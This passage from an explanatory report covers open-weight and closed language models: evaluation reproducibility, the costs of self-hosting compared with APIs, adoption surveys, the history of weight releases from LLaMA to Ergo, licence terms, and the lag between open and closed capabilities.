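Hosted copies can disappear too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it had measured through a hosting service in May and June 2026 were gone from that service by 17 August, including the open-weight Gemma 3 12B. Anyone who had downloaded Gemma could still run it, but might not know exactly how the host had set it up. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that hosts of the same model differed in speed, maximum prompt length and error handling. They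 work for AI Ping, the service that supplied their data. A researcher who needs a fixed model should therefore save the weights and run that copy.

### When a closed model is the right choice

Some questions are about closed models. To find out how chatbots affect the hundreds of millions of people who use them, or whether those chatbots give harmful advice, a researcher has to study those same chatbots. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* defends the use of the newest models for the same reason, and says the problem is claims that last longer than the model they are based on. A report of what GPT-4 did in June 2023 can remain correct after GPT-4 is gone, but generalising from it to "language models" requires further evidence.

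Providers could make results easier to reproduce by keeping old model versions available. But La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *The ARRT of Language-Models-as-a-Service*, point out that malicious users could go on exploiting the security flaws in those versions. They suggest giving only approved people access to old versions, or letting researchers register tests that the provider reruns at every update.

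Researchers can also publish every prompt and reply with its date. Chen and colleagues did this, and their critics used the published replies to show that GPT-4 had listed divisors without testing them.

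## Why do companies want the weights, and when does it pay to run them?

Companies mainly want open-weight models to spend less and depend less on one supplier. They can usually do both by renting such a model from a hosting company. Running the weights themselves pays if they can keep the GPUs busy, and for some uses it is the only option.

Large AI bills have made the question urgent. In January 2026, Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Financial Times. Tinder now sends some user requests to open-weight models. AT&T, which processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to raise that to 70% within a year.

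### Which reasons require a copy of the weights?

A company can rent an open-weight model from a host, which runs it for many customers, or run its own copy on GPUs it rents or buys.

| Reason | Is renting from a host enough? |
|---|---|
| Confidential data | Only if the law and the company's own rules let a host process it |
| A fixed version | Only if the host guarantees one |
| Independence from one supplier | Yes, while several hosts offer the model |
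| Speed | Usually |
| Offline use | No |
| Adaptation to a narrow task | Yes, if the customer can keep the trained weights |

Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that hospitals, law firms and banks often can't send data to an outside API, but can run a model on their own premises or in their own cloud account. Control over data can also matter outside these industries. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

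A fixed version matters to any company that has tested a model carefully and built a product around it. Customers with custom versions of GPT-4o, for example, will lose them when OpenAI shuts the model down in January 2027. Renting an open-weight model only partly solves this. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six open-weight models at competing hosts, repeated over 43 days. In that time some hosts left the market, limited requests or became less accurate without telling customers. Llama 3.3 70B got between 40% and 75% of multi-step maths questions right, depending on the host. A company that runs its own copy avoids these surprises, but it has to set the model up correctly.

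Renting an open model from a host works much better for independence. According to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), 16 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, while customers could get GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Claude Sonnet 4 had five providers, but they all charged the same price. Competition between hosts protects customers when a developer raises its own price. DeepSeek did this in August 2026, raising its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, by Mozilla's figures.

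The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The head of AI at SmartBear, a software company, told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that open-weight models avoid the risk of an AI lab launching a competing product.

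Hosts can also compete on speed. Umans, a hosting company, reports in *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* that its users typically get 367 tokens per second from DeepSeek V4 Flash, while DeepSeek's own published measurements end near 230. But open weights alone don't make a model fast. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 produced about 33 tokens per second in July 2026, less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5. Offline use requires a copy of the model on the device. For example, farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

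Companies can adapt closed models too, as Thomson Reuters did with OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, but they lose the adapted model when the provider retires the base model. With an open-weight model and a service such as Tinker, they can keep the adapted model without owning a GPU.

### When does running a model cost less than an API?

In Cottier's 2022 comparison, renting eight A100 GPUs to run BLOOM cost $10 an hour, or $240 a day, with a three-month minimum. Running constantly, the GPUs could generate about 200 million tokens a day, or 150 million English words. At OpenAI's price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the same amount of text from GPT-3 cost $4,000. The two options therefore cost the same if a customer used 6% of the GPUs' capacity.

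The general formula is

u = (H + S) / (C × P)

where u is the share of capacity at which the costs are equal. H is the hourly cost of the hardware and S is the hourly cost of the staff. C is the number of tokens, in millions, that the machine can process in an hour, and P is the API's price per million tokens. For BLOOM, with no staff costs, that is 10 / (8.33 × 20) = 0.06. If u comes out above 1, the API is cheaper even when the machine is always busy.

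Leaving out staff understates the cost of running BLOOM. Cottier thought a very good computer science graduate might need three months to get it running. At a salary of $100,000 a year, that work would cost $25,000, which is more than the cost of renting the GPUs for 100 days.

### The same comparison with 2026 prices

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each. It can run on a server with eight B300s, a newer NVIDIA GPU. *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* uses a cost estimate of $3.00 per B300 per hour, so H is $24. A small customer may well pay more, since this isn't a rental quote. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that the largest cloud companies can own a B300 for $2.26 an hour.

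Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists 6,083 tokens per second per GPU for Kimi K3 on coding tasks when each user gets 50 tokens per second. For eight GPUs, C is therefore about 175 million tokens an hour. Most of these tokens are input, because a coding agent rereads its long context at every step. An average request to Umans contains 134,000 tokens of context and produces 800 tokens of output.

In July 2026, Kimi's list prices were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. But Umans can reuse earlier calculations for 96.8% of its context, and such input is much cheaper. Umans estimates that its mix of tokens would average about $0.50 per million at Kimi's list prices. If P is $0.50 and staff costs are excluded, the break-even point is 24 / (175 × 0.50), or 27% of capacity.

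Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, 3.3 times as much as Kimi. But Kimi needs more tokens for the same work. Running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, cost $5,631 with Fable and $2,437 with Kimi, so Fable was only 2.3 times as expensive. If that ratio also holds for Umans' kind of work, Fable costs about $1.16 for work that takes Kimi a million tokens.

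The table adds two engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each, or $46 an hour in total, and then a spare server, which is often necessary. Umans found an eight-GPU server advertised as available 99.46% of the time, which allows about 47 hours of downtime a year.

| Costs included | Break-even against Kimi's API | Break-even against Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 27% | 12% |
| One server and two engineers | 80% | 34% |
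| The same, plus a spare server | 107% | 46% |

So a company with one busy server can save money compared with Fable, but it will probably do better still by renting Kimi. It also needs much more work for the server than in 2022. Even without staff, it has to process about 500 million tokens a day to break even with Fable, compared with 12 million to break even with GPT-3. (The comparison is rough because the 12 million were all generated tokens, while most of the 500 million are repeated input.)

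Idle time alone can make running the weights more expensive than using an API. If a company's employees use its server only 40 hours a week, the server is idle 76% of the time, so its utilization can't reach even 27%. An API customer pays nothing for those idle hours. Larger companies can spread the cost of staff and spare capacity over more servers. With ten working servers, one spare and four engineers, the break-even point against Kimi's API falls to 41% utilization. AT&T's 45 billion tokens a day would keep about eleven of these servers fully occupied if its work resembled the coding tasks.

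Hardware matters just as much. At 200 tokens per second per user, Kimi on a B300 server costs about $0.40 per million tokens, which leaves little room below the API price. On two servers with older B200s, it costs between $0.70 and $2, so the company would lose money even at full capacity. Hosts also keep making their software more efficient. The cost of running GLM, another open-weight model, on B200s fell by 53% within two months in autumn 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*. A company that runs its own copy has to adopt such improvements too, or fall behind the hosts on cost.

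Mistakes can easily cost more than the tokens. At these prices, a request of Umans' average size costs about 7 cents with Kimi's API and about 16 cents with Fable. If an employee's time costs $1 a minute, one extra minute spent correcting Kimi's work on every eleventh request cancels the saving. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Fable was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. The difference in quality may not matter for sorting messages into categories, but it could easily justify the higher price for legal or financial work.

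### Buying the hardware

A company that buys its GPUs has to ask how long they take to pay for themselves. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated this as

t = K / (A − E)

where K is the price of the GPUs, A is the monthly API bill they replace and E is the monthly cost of electricity. Pan and colleagues compared nine open-weight models with closed models at 2025 prices. Models with up to 32 billion parameters, on a $2,000 graphics card, paid for themselves in 0.3 to 3 months. Kimi K2, on sixteen A100s costing $240,000, took between 9 and 69 months.

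These estimates are too favourable to buying, especially for small companies, because they assume the hardware works at full capacity throughout the working day and leave out staff and maintenance. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but the graphics card in their calculation processes about 127 million. For a business that uses 10 million, the card would take more than two years to pay for itself against GPT-5, rather than the 2.3 months in their table.

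They also count two output tokens for every input token, although business users usually send far more text than they get back. Output tokens cost more, so this inflates the API bill. They compare local models only with closed ones, although a company could rent the same open-weight model from a host for much less.

### Why open models reach production less often

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed models and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

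The share of professional developers with closed models in production rose from 54% at companies with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000. The share for open models stayed between 53% and 57% across company sizes. SlashData concludes that money and expertise can't be the main obstacle to using open models, since large companies have more of both.

Developers who used open models named these difficulties most often:

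| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |

Privacy is both a major reason to want an open model and a major worry for people who use one. A company that keeps its data on its own servers must also protect those servers and prove to auditors that it has.

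SlashData's conclusion about large companies is plausible, but the survey doesn't establish it. Large companies may already have contracts with closed providers, or may use open models mainly for experiments. Poor performance was one of the least common complaints, at 17%, but that figure could be too low, because developers who found open models too weak may have stopped using them before the survey.

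Mozilla has an interest in the results because it campaigns for open-source AI. When it announced the report, it told readers to "be owners, not renters". The production gap is more believable because it doesn't help Mozilla's case. Mozilla's explanation of the gap needs more caution, because Mozilla wants people to build better tools for running open models.

### Why buyers still pay more for closed models

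Frank Nagle, an economist at MIT, and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied daily use and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Open models typically scored about 90% as well as closed ones on tests, but cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models.

Nagle and Yue found that many customers paid more for models that scored worse on tests, so although a 10% higher score could be worth paying for, it doesn't explain these purchases. Qwen3 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on a test of graduate-level science questions (75% against 67%) and on a coding test (52% against 46%). GPT-4.1 was far more popular, even though it cost $2.00 per million tokens and Qwen3 cost $0.18. In most versions of their statistical analysis, open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models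 with similar prices and test scores.

To estimate how much customers could save, Nagle and Yue compared each closed model on OpenRouter with open models, week by week. If an open model was both cheaper and better on a test, they calculated the bill as if it had handled all the closed model's tokens. The typical saving was about 70% of total spending, which would be $24.8 billion a year in an estimated $35.1 billion market for AI models sold through APIs.

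The figure of $24.8 billion is much less certain than the pattern on OpenRouter, which handled only about 1% of that market. The calculation leaves out the cost of switching and assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for a task, which isn't true of Kimi and Fable. It also uses the lowest price from any host, though the results held up with the median price. He and colleagues found that in 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host was more than five percentage points less accurate than the best one. Nagle is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

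Habit probably explains part of the pattern, since Nagle and Yue point out that customers could have got some of the savings by moving to newer closed models. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports Nagle's view that some companies wrongly believe an open model will make their private data public. A company that runs the model itself can keep its data on its own servers.

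Other reasons for staying with an API provider are sensible. A company may have spent months adjusting its prompts and software to one model's behaviour. Banks, hospitals and public agencies need a supplier that will sign a contract, document how it handles data and accept liability, none of which comes with a downloaded file. Some could get these assurances from a company that hosts open models, but they would have to check each host as well as the model.

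Some closed models are also better in ways that the tests in Nagle and Yue's study could miss. In Mozilla's own comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts hidden in a text of a million tokens, while DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), the chief executive of DevRev, which makes customer-support software, said that open-weight and frontier models were almost equally accurate on business tasks in the company's own benchmark. Both results could be right, because many business tasks don't involve a million tokens of text.

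Lower prices alone don't seem to attract many customers. *State of AI* (2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But this is a comparison between different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a provider cut the price of one model.

Customers have also become more willing to switch since Nagle and Yue's study. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs handled only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their total use was still growing. Many customers who kept paying more in 2025 were probably held back by temporary obstacles, such as habit or the work of switching.

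Large companies may take longer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's customers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch, and that its data excludes businesses that negotiate their own contracts. In August 2026, Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp that open-weight models were one of the top three subjects clients raised, but he had not yet seen clients use them at scale.

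## Who has released model weights since GPT-3, and why?

In 2022, people who wanted the weights of a model the size of GPT-3 had little choice beyond BLOOM and OPT, and they could get OPT only if Meta approved their application. By December 2026, anyone could download models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. Most of the newer models come from companies that hope to earn money from something else, such as chips, cloud services or their own API. When publishing a model would threaten that income, these companies tend to keep it private or add conditions to its licence.

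### LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that limited access to large models was holding back research into how they work and how to make them less biased, and that smaller models would help researchers with little computing power.

*LLaMA* (2023) reports that LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. Meta had trained it on about a trillion tokens, roughly what Cottier had calculated a model of about that size would need to match GPT-3. Its weights took up only 26 GB, so a single A100 could run it. A university group with one good GPU could now run a better model than GPT-3, so OpenAI's argument that hardly anyone could use downloaded weights no longer held.

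Meta still wanted to decide who got the weights, so it considered each request individually and licensed them only for noncommercial research. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that somebody posted LLaMA on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. The post was a torrent, which lets people copy a file from one another's computers. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and defended its approach as a balance between "responsibility and openness". It also asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to take down a user's copy for copyright infringement.

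It is hard to share weights with a large research community and still keep them private, because a gated release fails if even one recipient leaks the file or lets somebody steal it. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking the model. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody leaks it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 100 people, it is about 90%.

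### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. Stanford researchers soon found a cheap way to fix this, published on 13 March as *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They used 175 instruction-response pairs written by people as examples in prompts to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's API-only models, which generated 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the generated examples, which took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

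Vicuna followed on 30 March. A team from several universities made it by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The team saved money by renting spare GPUs that the cloud company could take back at any time, and used software that resumed training after an interruption.

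These projects were cheap because Meta had already paid to train the original models. Training LLaMA-13B took 135,000 GPU-hours, about 700 times as many as Vicuna's one day of training on eight GPUs. At $1.25 per GPU-hour, the rental price in Cottier's comparison for BLOOM, it would have cost almost $170,000.

Both models scored close to OpenAI's in their developers' tests, but the tests were weak. Five of Alpaca's student authors compared its answers with text-davinci-003's in a blind test, preferring Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. LMSYS had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "non-scientific" and found that GPT-4 was not very good at judging maths and coding answers. Vicuna struggled with reasoning and maths, and Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. The two models had probably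 learned to sound like OpenAI's models without learning to do everything those models could.

Alpaca didn't depend on the leak, since Meta meant to approve university researchers for access to LLaMA. Taori and colleagues asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. They later took down their public demo, partly because its content filters weren't good enough. But the leak let people who had never applied to Meta do similar work. On 14 March, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that LLaMA was already running on an old Pixel 5 phone, at one second per token. By early April, a version of Alpaca fine-tuned with LoRA could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi computer, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

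Businesses couldn't legally do much with any of this, because LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use and OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

### The main releases from Llama 2 to Ergo

Meta removed the first of these obstacles in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. Many other developers have published weights since then. These releases made the most difference to who could use what:

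| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters in the largest version | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 70 billion | Meta's own, with conditions |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | 405 billion | Meta's own, with conditions |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | MIT |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 235 billion | Apache 2.0 |
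| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | About 120 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own, with conditions |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta | About 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | Amazon's own, with conditions |

Mistral AI, a startup in Paris, released its first model with fewer conditions than Meta had attached to Llama 2. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, under a licence that let people train other models on its output. DeepSeek did this itself by distilling R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models.

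In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with published weights since GPT-2. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*, the larger version runs on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one, with about 20 billion parameters, runs on a home computer with 16 GB.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot, based in Beijing, announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 trained with much more reinforcement learning. Customers could use it from 23 October, and Moonshot promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by the next day, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

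American developers released few original models of this size. Their largest in the first seven months of 2026 were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines' Inkling, with 952 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face. The report also says that most American releases with more than 100 billion parameters were versions of Chinese models, fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular hardware.

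### What do companies gain by giving weights away?

Chipmakers have a reason to publish weights, because people need chips to run them. But Nvidia hasn't always done so. Cottier pointed out in 2022 that it had published the training code for its Megatron language model but not the weights. The code encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's chips, which they might not have needed to do if Nvidia had released the weights too.

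That calculation looks different now that running popular models takes more computing than developing them. A free model can lead to many chip sales even if nobody retrains it. In the first seven months of 2026, Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 model repositories on Hugging Face, many of them optimised for the company's own chips.

Cloud companies have a similar incentive. Amazon (2026) presented Ergo as a response to customers, who had said open weights "put them in control of their AI". Anyone can download Ergo and run it on other hardware. But according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, Amazon also offers a preview of a faster version that produces 2,200 tokens per second on Amazon's own chips, compared with a little over 400 for its standard service. Amazon can therefore profit from Ergo when customers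 try the free weights and then decide to pay Amazon to run them. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and 李 (2026) explains its Qwen releases in the same way in *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？*, a summary of an American article.

Moonshot earns money from its API even though it publishes its weights. Its annual revenue rate passed $100 million in March 2026, about a month after it released the open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some businesses offered to pay in advance to secure computing capacity. This shows that a developer can give away its weights and still find customers, though publishing them may not have increased sales, since a good API-only model might have sold just as well. Moonshot also opened its own API before other hosts could get the weights, which gave it a head start of eleven days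 with K3 and about twelve with K3.1 Pro.

Thinking Machines probably has a similar reason for publishing Inkling. Its Tinker service charges customers to fine-tune open-weight models, and a good model of its own gives them another one to fine-tune.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it an unusual reason to release the weights of gpt-oss. According to GeekWire, Microsoft had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's API on its cloud, but those rights didn't cover models under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Amazon could offer gpt-oss to its customers. OpenAI was also under pressure from Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing models.

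### Meta's reasons, and competition between countries

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it can give away a model that a competitor would have to sell. Fortune (2023) described LLaMA as an attempt to attract attention in a field that had recently focused on Google and Microsoft. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, didn't want to depend on another company's AI the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. If many companies build on Llama, they also write software and improve hardware that Meta can use.

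This explains the releases better than Meta's stated commitment to open science does, since Meta later stopped publishing its best models. Meta released its last open-weight Llama models in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released because very capable AI would raise new safety concerns. Meta then launched its next family of models, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights.

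On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg changed course again and announced that Meta would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and release Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. He argued that superintelligence should be distributed widely, and called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could keep AI safe (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*). Meta seems to have released the Muse Spark weights, because Amazon included a "Muse Spark Open" in a comparison of open-weight models in December.

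Zuckerberg may simply have changed his mind about the risks, but the commercial situation had changed too. Developers were increasingly using Chinese models, and Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told CNBC that there was "an insatiable demand for non-Chinese open models". In the same essay, Zuckerberg asked the US government to loosen restrictions on training data, which he said put American labs at a disadvantage. The claim that open American models serve the national interest helps Meta make that request.

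Amazon used the same selling point, saying its customers particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). In China, the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated Kimi K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). This is evidence that officials are proud of such releases, but not that they ordered or paid for them.

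Developers may also release weights to help with recruitment. Cottier argued that credible demonstrations of what a model can do attract staff, funding and users, and that good researchers like to publish their work. But a detailed paper can provide much of the same benefit without the weights. Belief in open research probably mattered most for groups with little to sell, such as EleutherAI and BigScience.

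### Why do some developers keep their best models?

The more a company earns from a model, the more it risks by publishing the weights. Hosting companies can sell the same model without having paid to train it, and competitors can study and build on it. Cottier listed several other reasons for secrecy, including fear of misuse and a wish to avoid regulators' attention.

Many companies compromise by publishing some models and selling access to better ones. Google publishes Gemma but keeps Gemini's weights private. OpenAI published gpt-oss, which was weaker than its leading models. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but offers some of its strongest, sold under the name Max, only through an API. It did this again in April 2026 with Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, according to Machine Herald (2026).

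Counting the organisations that have released open-weight models can make the industry look more open than it is. In January 2026, Stoltz and colleagues listed 23 organisations and marked 21 of them, all except Anthropic and Cohere, as having open-weight models. But the table puts Gemma and Gemini in a single row, so the tick there means only that Google has released the weights of at least one model.

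Companies have also moved from API-only access to open weights. Mistral launched the first version of its flagship model, Mistral Large, through an API only in 2024. Amazon's comparison lists Mistral Large 4 among the open-weight models.

### What the licences allow

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people use, change, share and sell a model, as long as they keep the required legal notices. Apache 2.0 also gives users rights to the contributors' relevant patents and requires them to mark files they have changed. Neither licence is enough on its own to make a model open source.

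Other companies wrote their own licences to protect themselves from particular kinds of competitor.

| Model | Who the condition applies to | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released it | Get permission from Meta |
| Kimi K2 | Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" prominently |
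| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models and have had revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
| Ergo | Companies that offer Ergo as a service and have had revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | Sign an agreement with Amazon |

Meta's limit affected only a handful of the world's largest technology companies. Meta counted users only in the month before the release, so a startup that passed 700 million users later would not have needed permission. But the Llama 2 licence also barred anyone from using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1, though anyone who trained a model on Llama's output and distributed it had to begin its name with "Llama".

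The limits for Kimi K3 and Ergo affect many more companies. Willison (2026) quotes the K3 clause, which counts the total revenue of a company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. A large cloud company therefore needs an agreement even if it expects to earn very little from Kimi. Ergo's licence also combines the revenue of a company and its affiliates, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Neither clause applies to a business that runs the model only for its own staff, however large the business is.

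Such terms can weaken competition between hosts, which is one of the main benefits of open weights for customers. On the day Moonshot published K3, seven providers offered it on OpenRouter, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. Other hosts may have found it hard to run such a large model for less, but the bigger ones also needed an agreement with Moonshot before they could undercut it. 李 compares these licences with those of database companies such as MongoDB, which changed their terms to stop cloud companies from profiting from their work without paying.

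Chinese developers use more permissive licences on average than American ones. In the first seven months of 2026, they released 178 models with more than 20 billion parameters, and 81% of these had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, according to 华尔街见闻. Among American models of that size, 29% had one of these licences, 41% had custom terms, and 30% had no clearly stated licence. A company can easily download a model without a licence, but it can't be sure what it is allowed to do with the model. The figures include modified versions of existing models, so they don't reflect only the original developers' choices.

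DeepSeek and Zhipu, the developer of GLM, have released models with between 700 billion and 1.65 trillion parameters under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive. Developers of very large models therefore don't have to impose restrictions like Moonshot's, which are a business decision.

### Did Cottier's forecast come true?

Cottier wrote in 2022 that EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had released models in reaction to the leading developers' secrecy. He expected such releases to continue for at least five years. He was 70% confident that at least one developer would want to spread its models and be able to match the best results within a year. He was 80% confident that less wealthy groups would remain frustrated by their lack of access, and thought this would persuade a richer organisation to help them.

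Cottier thought it more likely than not that the reaction would become much weaker after the five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead for anyone to copy or because even developers who favoured openness would decide that publishing such powerful models was too dangerous.

Four years later, the first part of the forecast has held up well. Cottier named Meta as a developer that might keep up with the leaders and share its models. Meta did so for a while, and then Chinese companies took over. In Amazon's coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6%, ahead of the 55.3% scored by GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Kimi was still well behind the newest closed models, but the lag was within the year that Cottier allowed.

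Cottier was less accurate about why companies would publish. He expected commercial incentives to favour secrecy overall, and thought openness would depend largely on someone sympathising with researchers or agreeing with them. But Nvidia, Amazon, Alibaba and Moonshot all have ways to make money from models they give away. The supply of open weights therefore depends less on goodwill than it did in 2022 and more on whether each company still profits from publishing.

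He also gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed on average each year. He was right about their best models but not about their smaller ones, since Google and OpenAI now publish weights they would probably have kept private in 2022.

The predicted decline can't be tested properly until after the end of 2027. So far, neither of the causes Cottier named has stopped the releases, although Meta's temporary retreat in 2025 and 2026 came with a warning about safety. There are signs that companies may instead keep publishing large models but charge the hosts that profit from them, a possibility Cottier didn't mention.

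## How quickly do capabilities reach open-weight models, and who uses them?

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are usually three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The exact figure depends on the task and on what counts as catching up. People seem to use the largest open-weight models mostly through hosting companies, while the models they download are overwhelmingly small.

### How to calculate a lag

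The calculation starts with an open-weight model's score on some test:

lag = date the weights came out − date a closed model first scored at least as high

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. For customers willing to use Moonshot's own API, which opened on 23 October, the lag was 52 days.

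The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so its lag had reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a score Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released it and 177 days behind two days later.

This makes average lags hard to compare, because an average over every day will be longer than an average over release dates, even if both use the same scores. If an open-weight model is L days behind when it comes out, and the next record-breaking one follows G days later, the lag averages L + G/2 over the days between the two releases. With L = 64 and G = 60, that is 94 days.

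The lag also varies a lot between releases. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on another Artificial Analysis index, has a much wider range, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, with a lag of about 4.3 months by Raschka's measure. The two indexes aren't strictly comparable, but R1 alone seems to have cut the lag by more than half. A trend drawn through a few such points may be misleading.

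### Why the estimates differ

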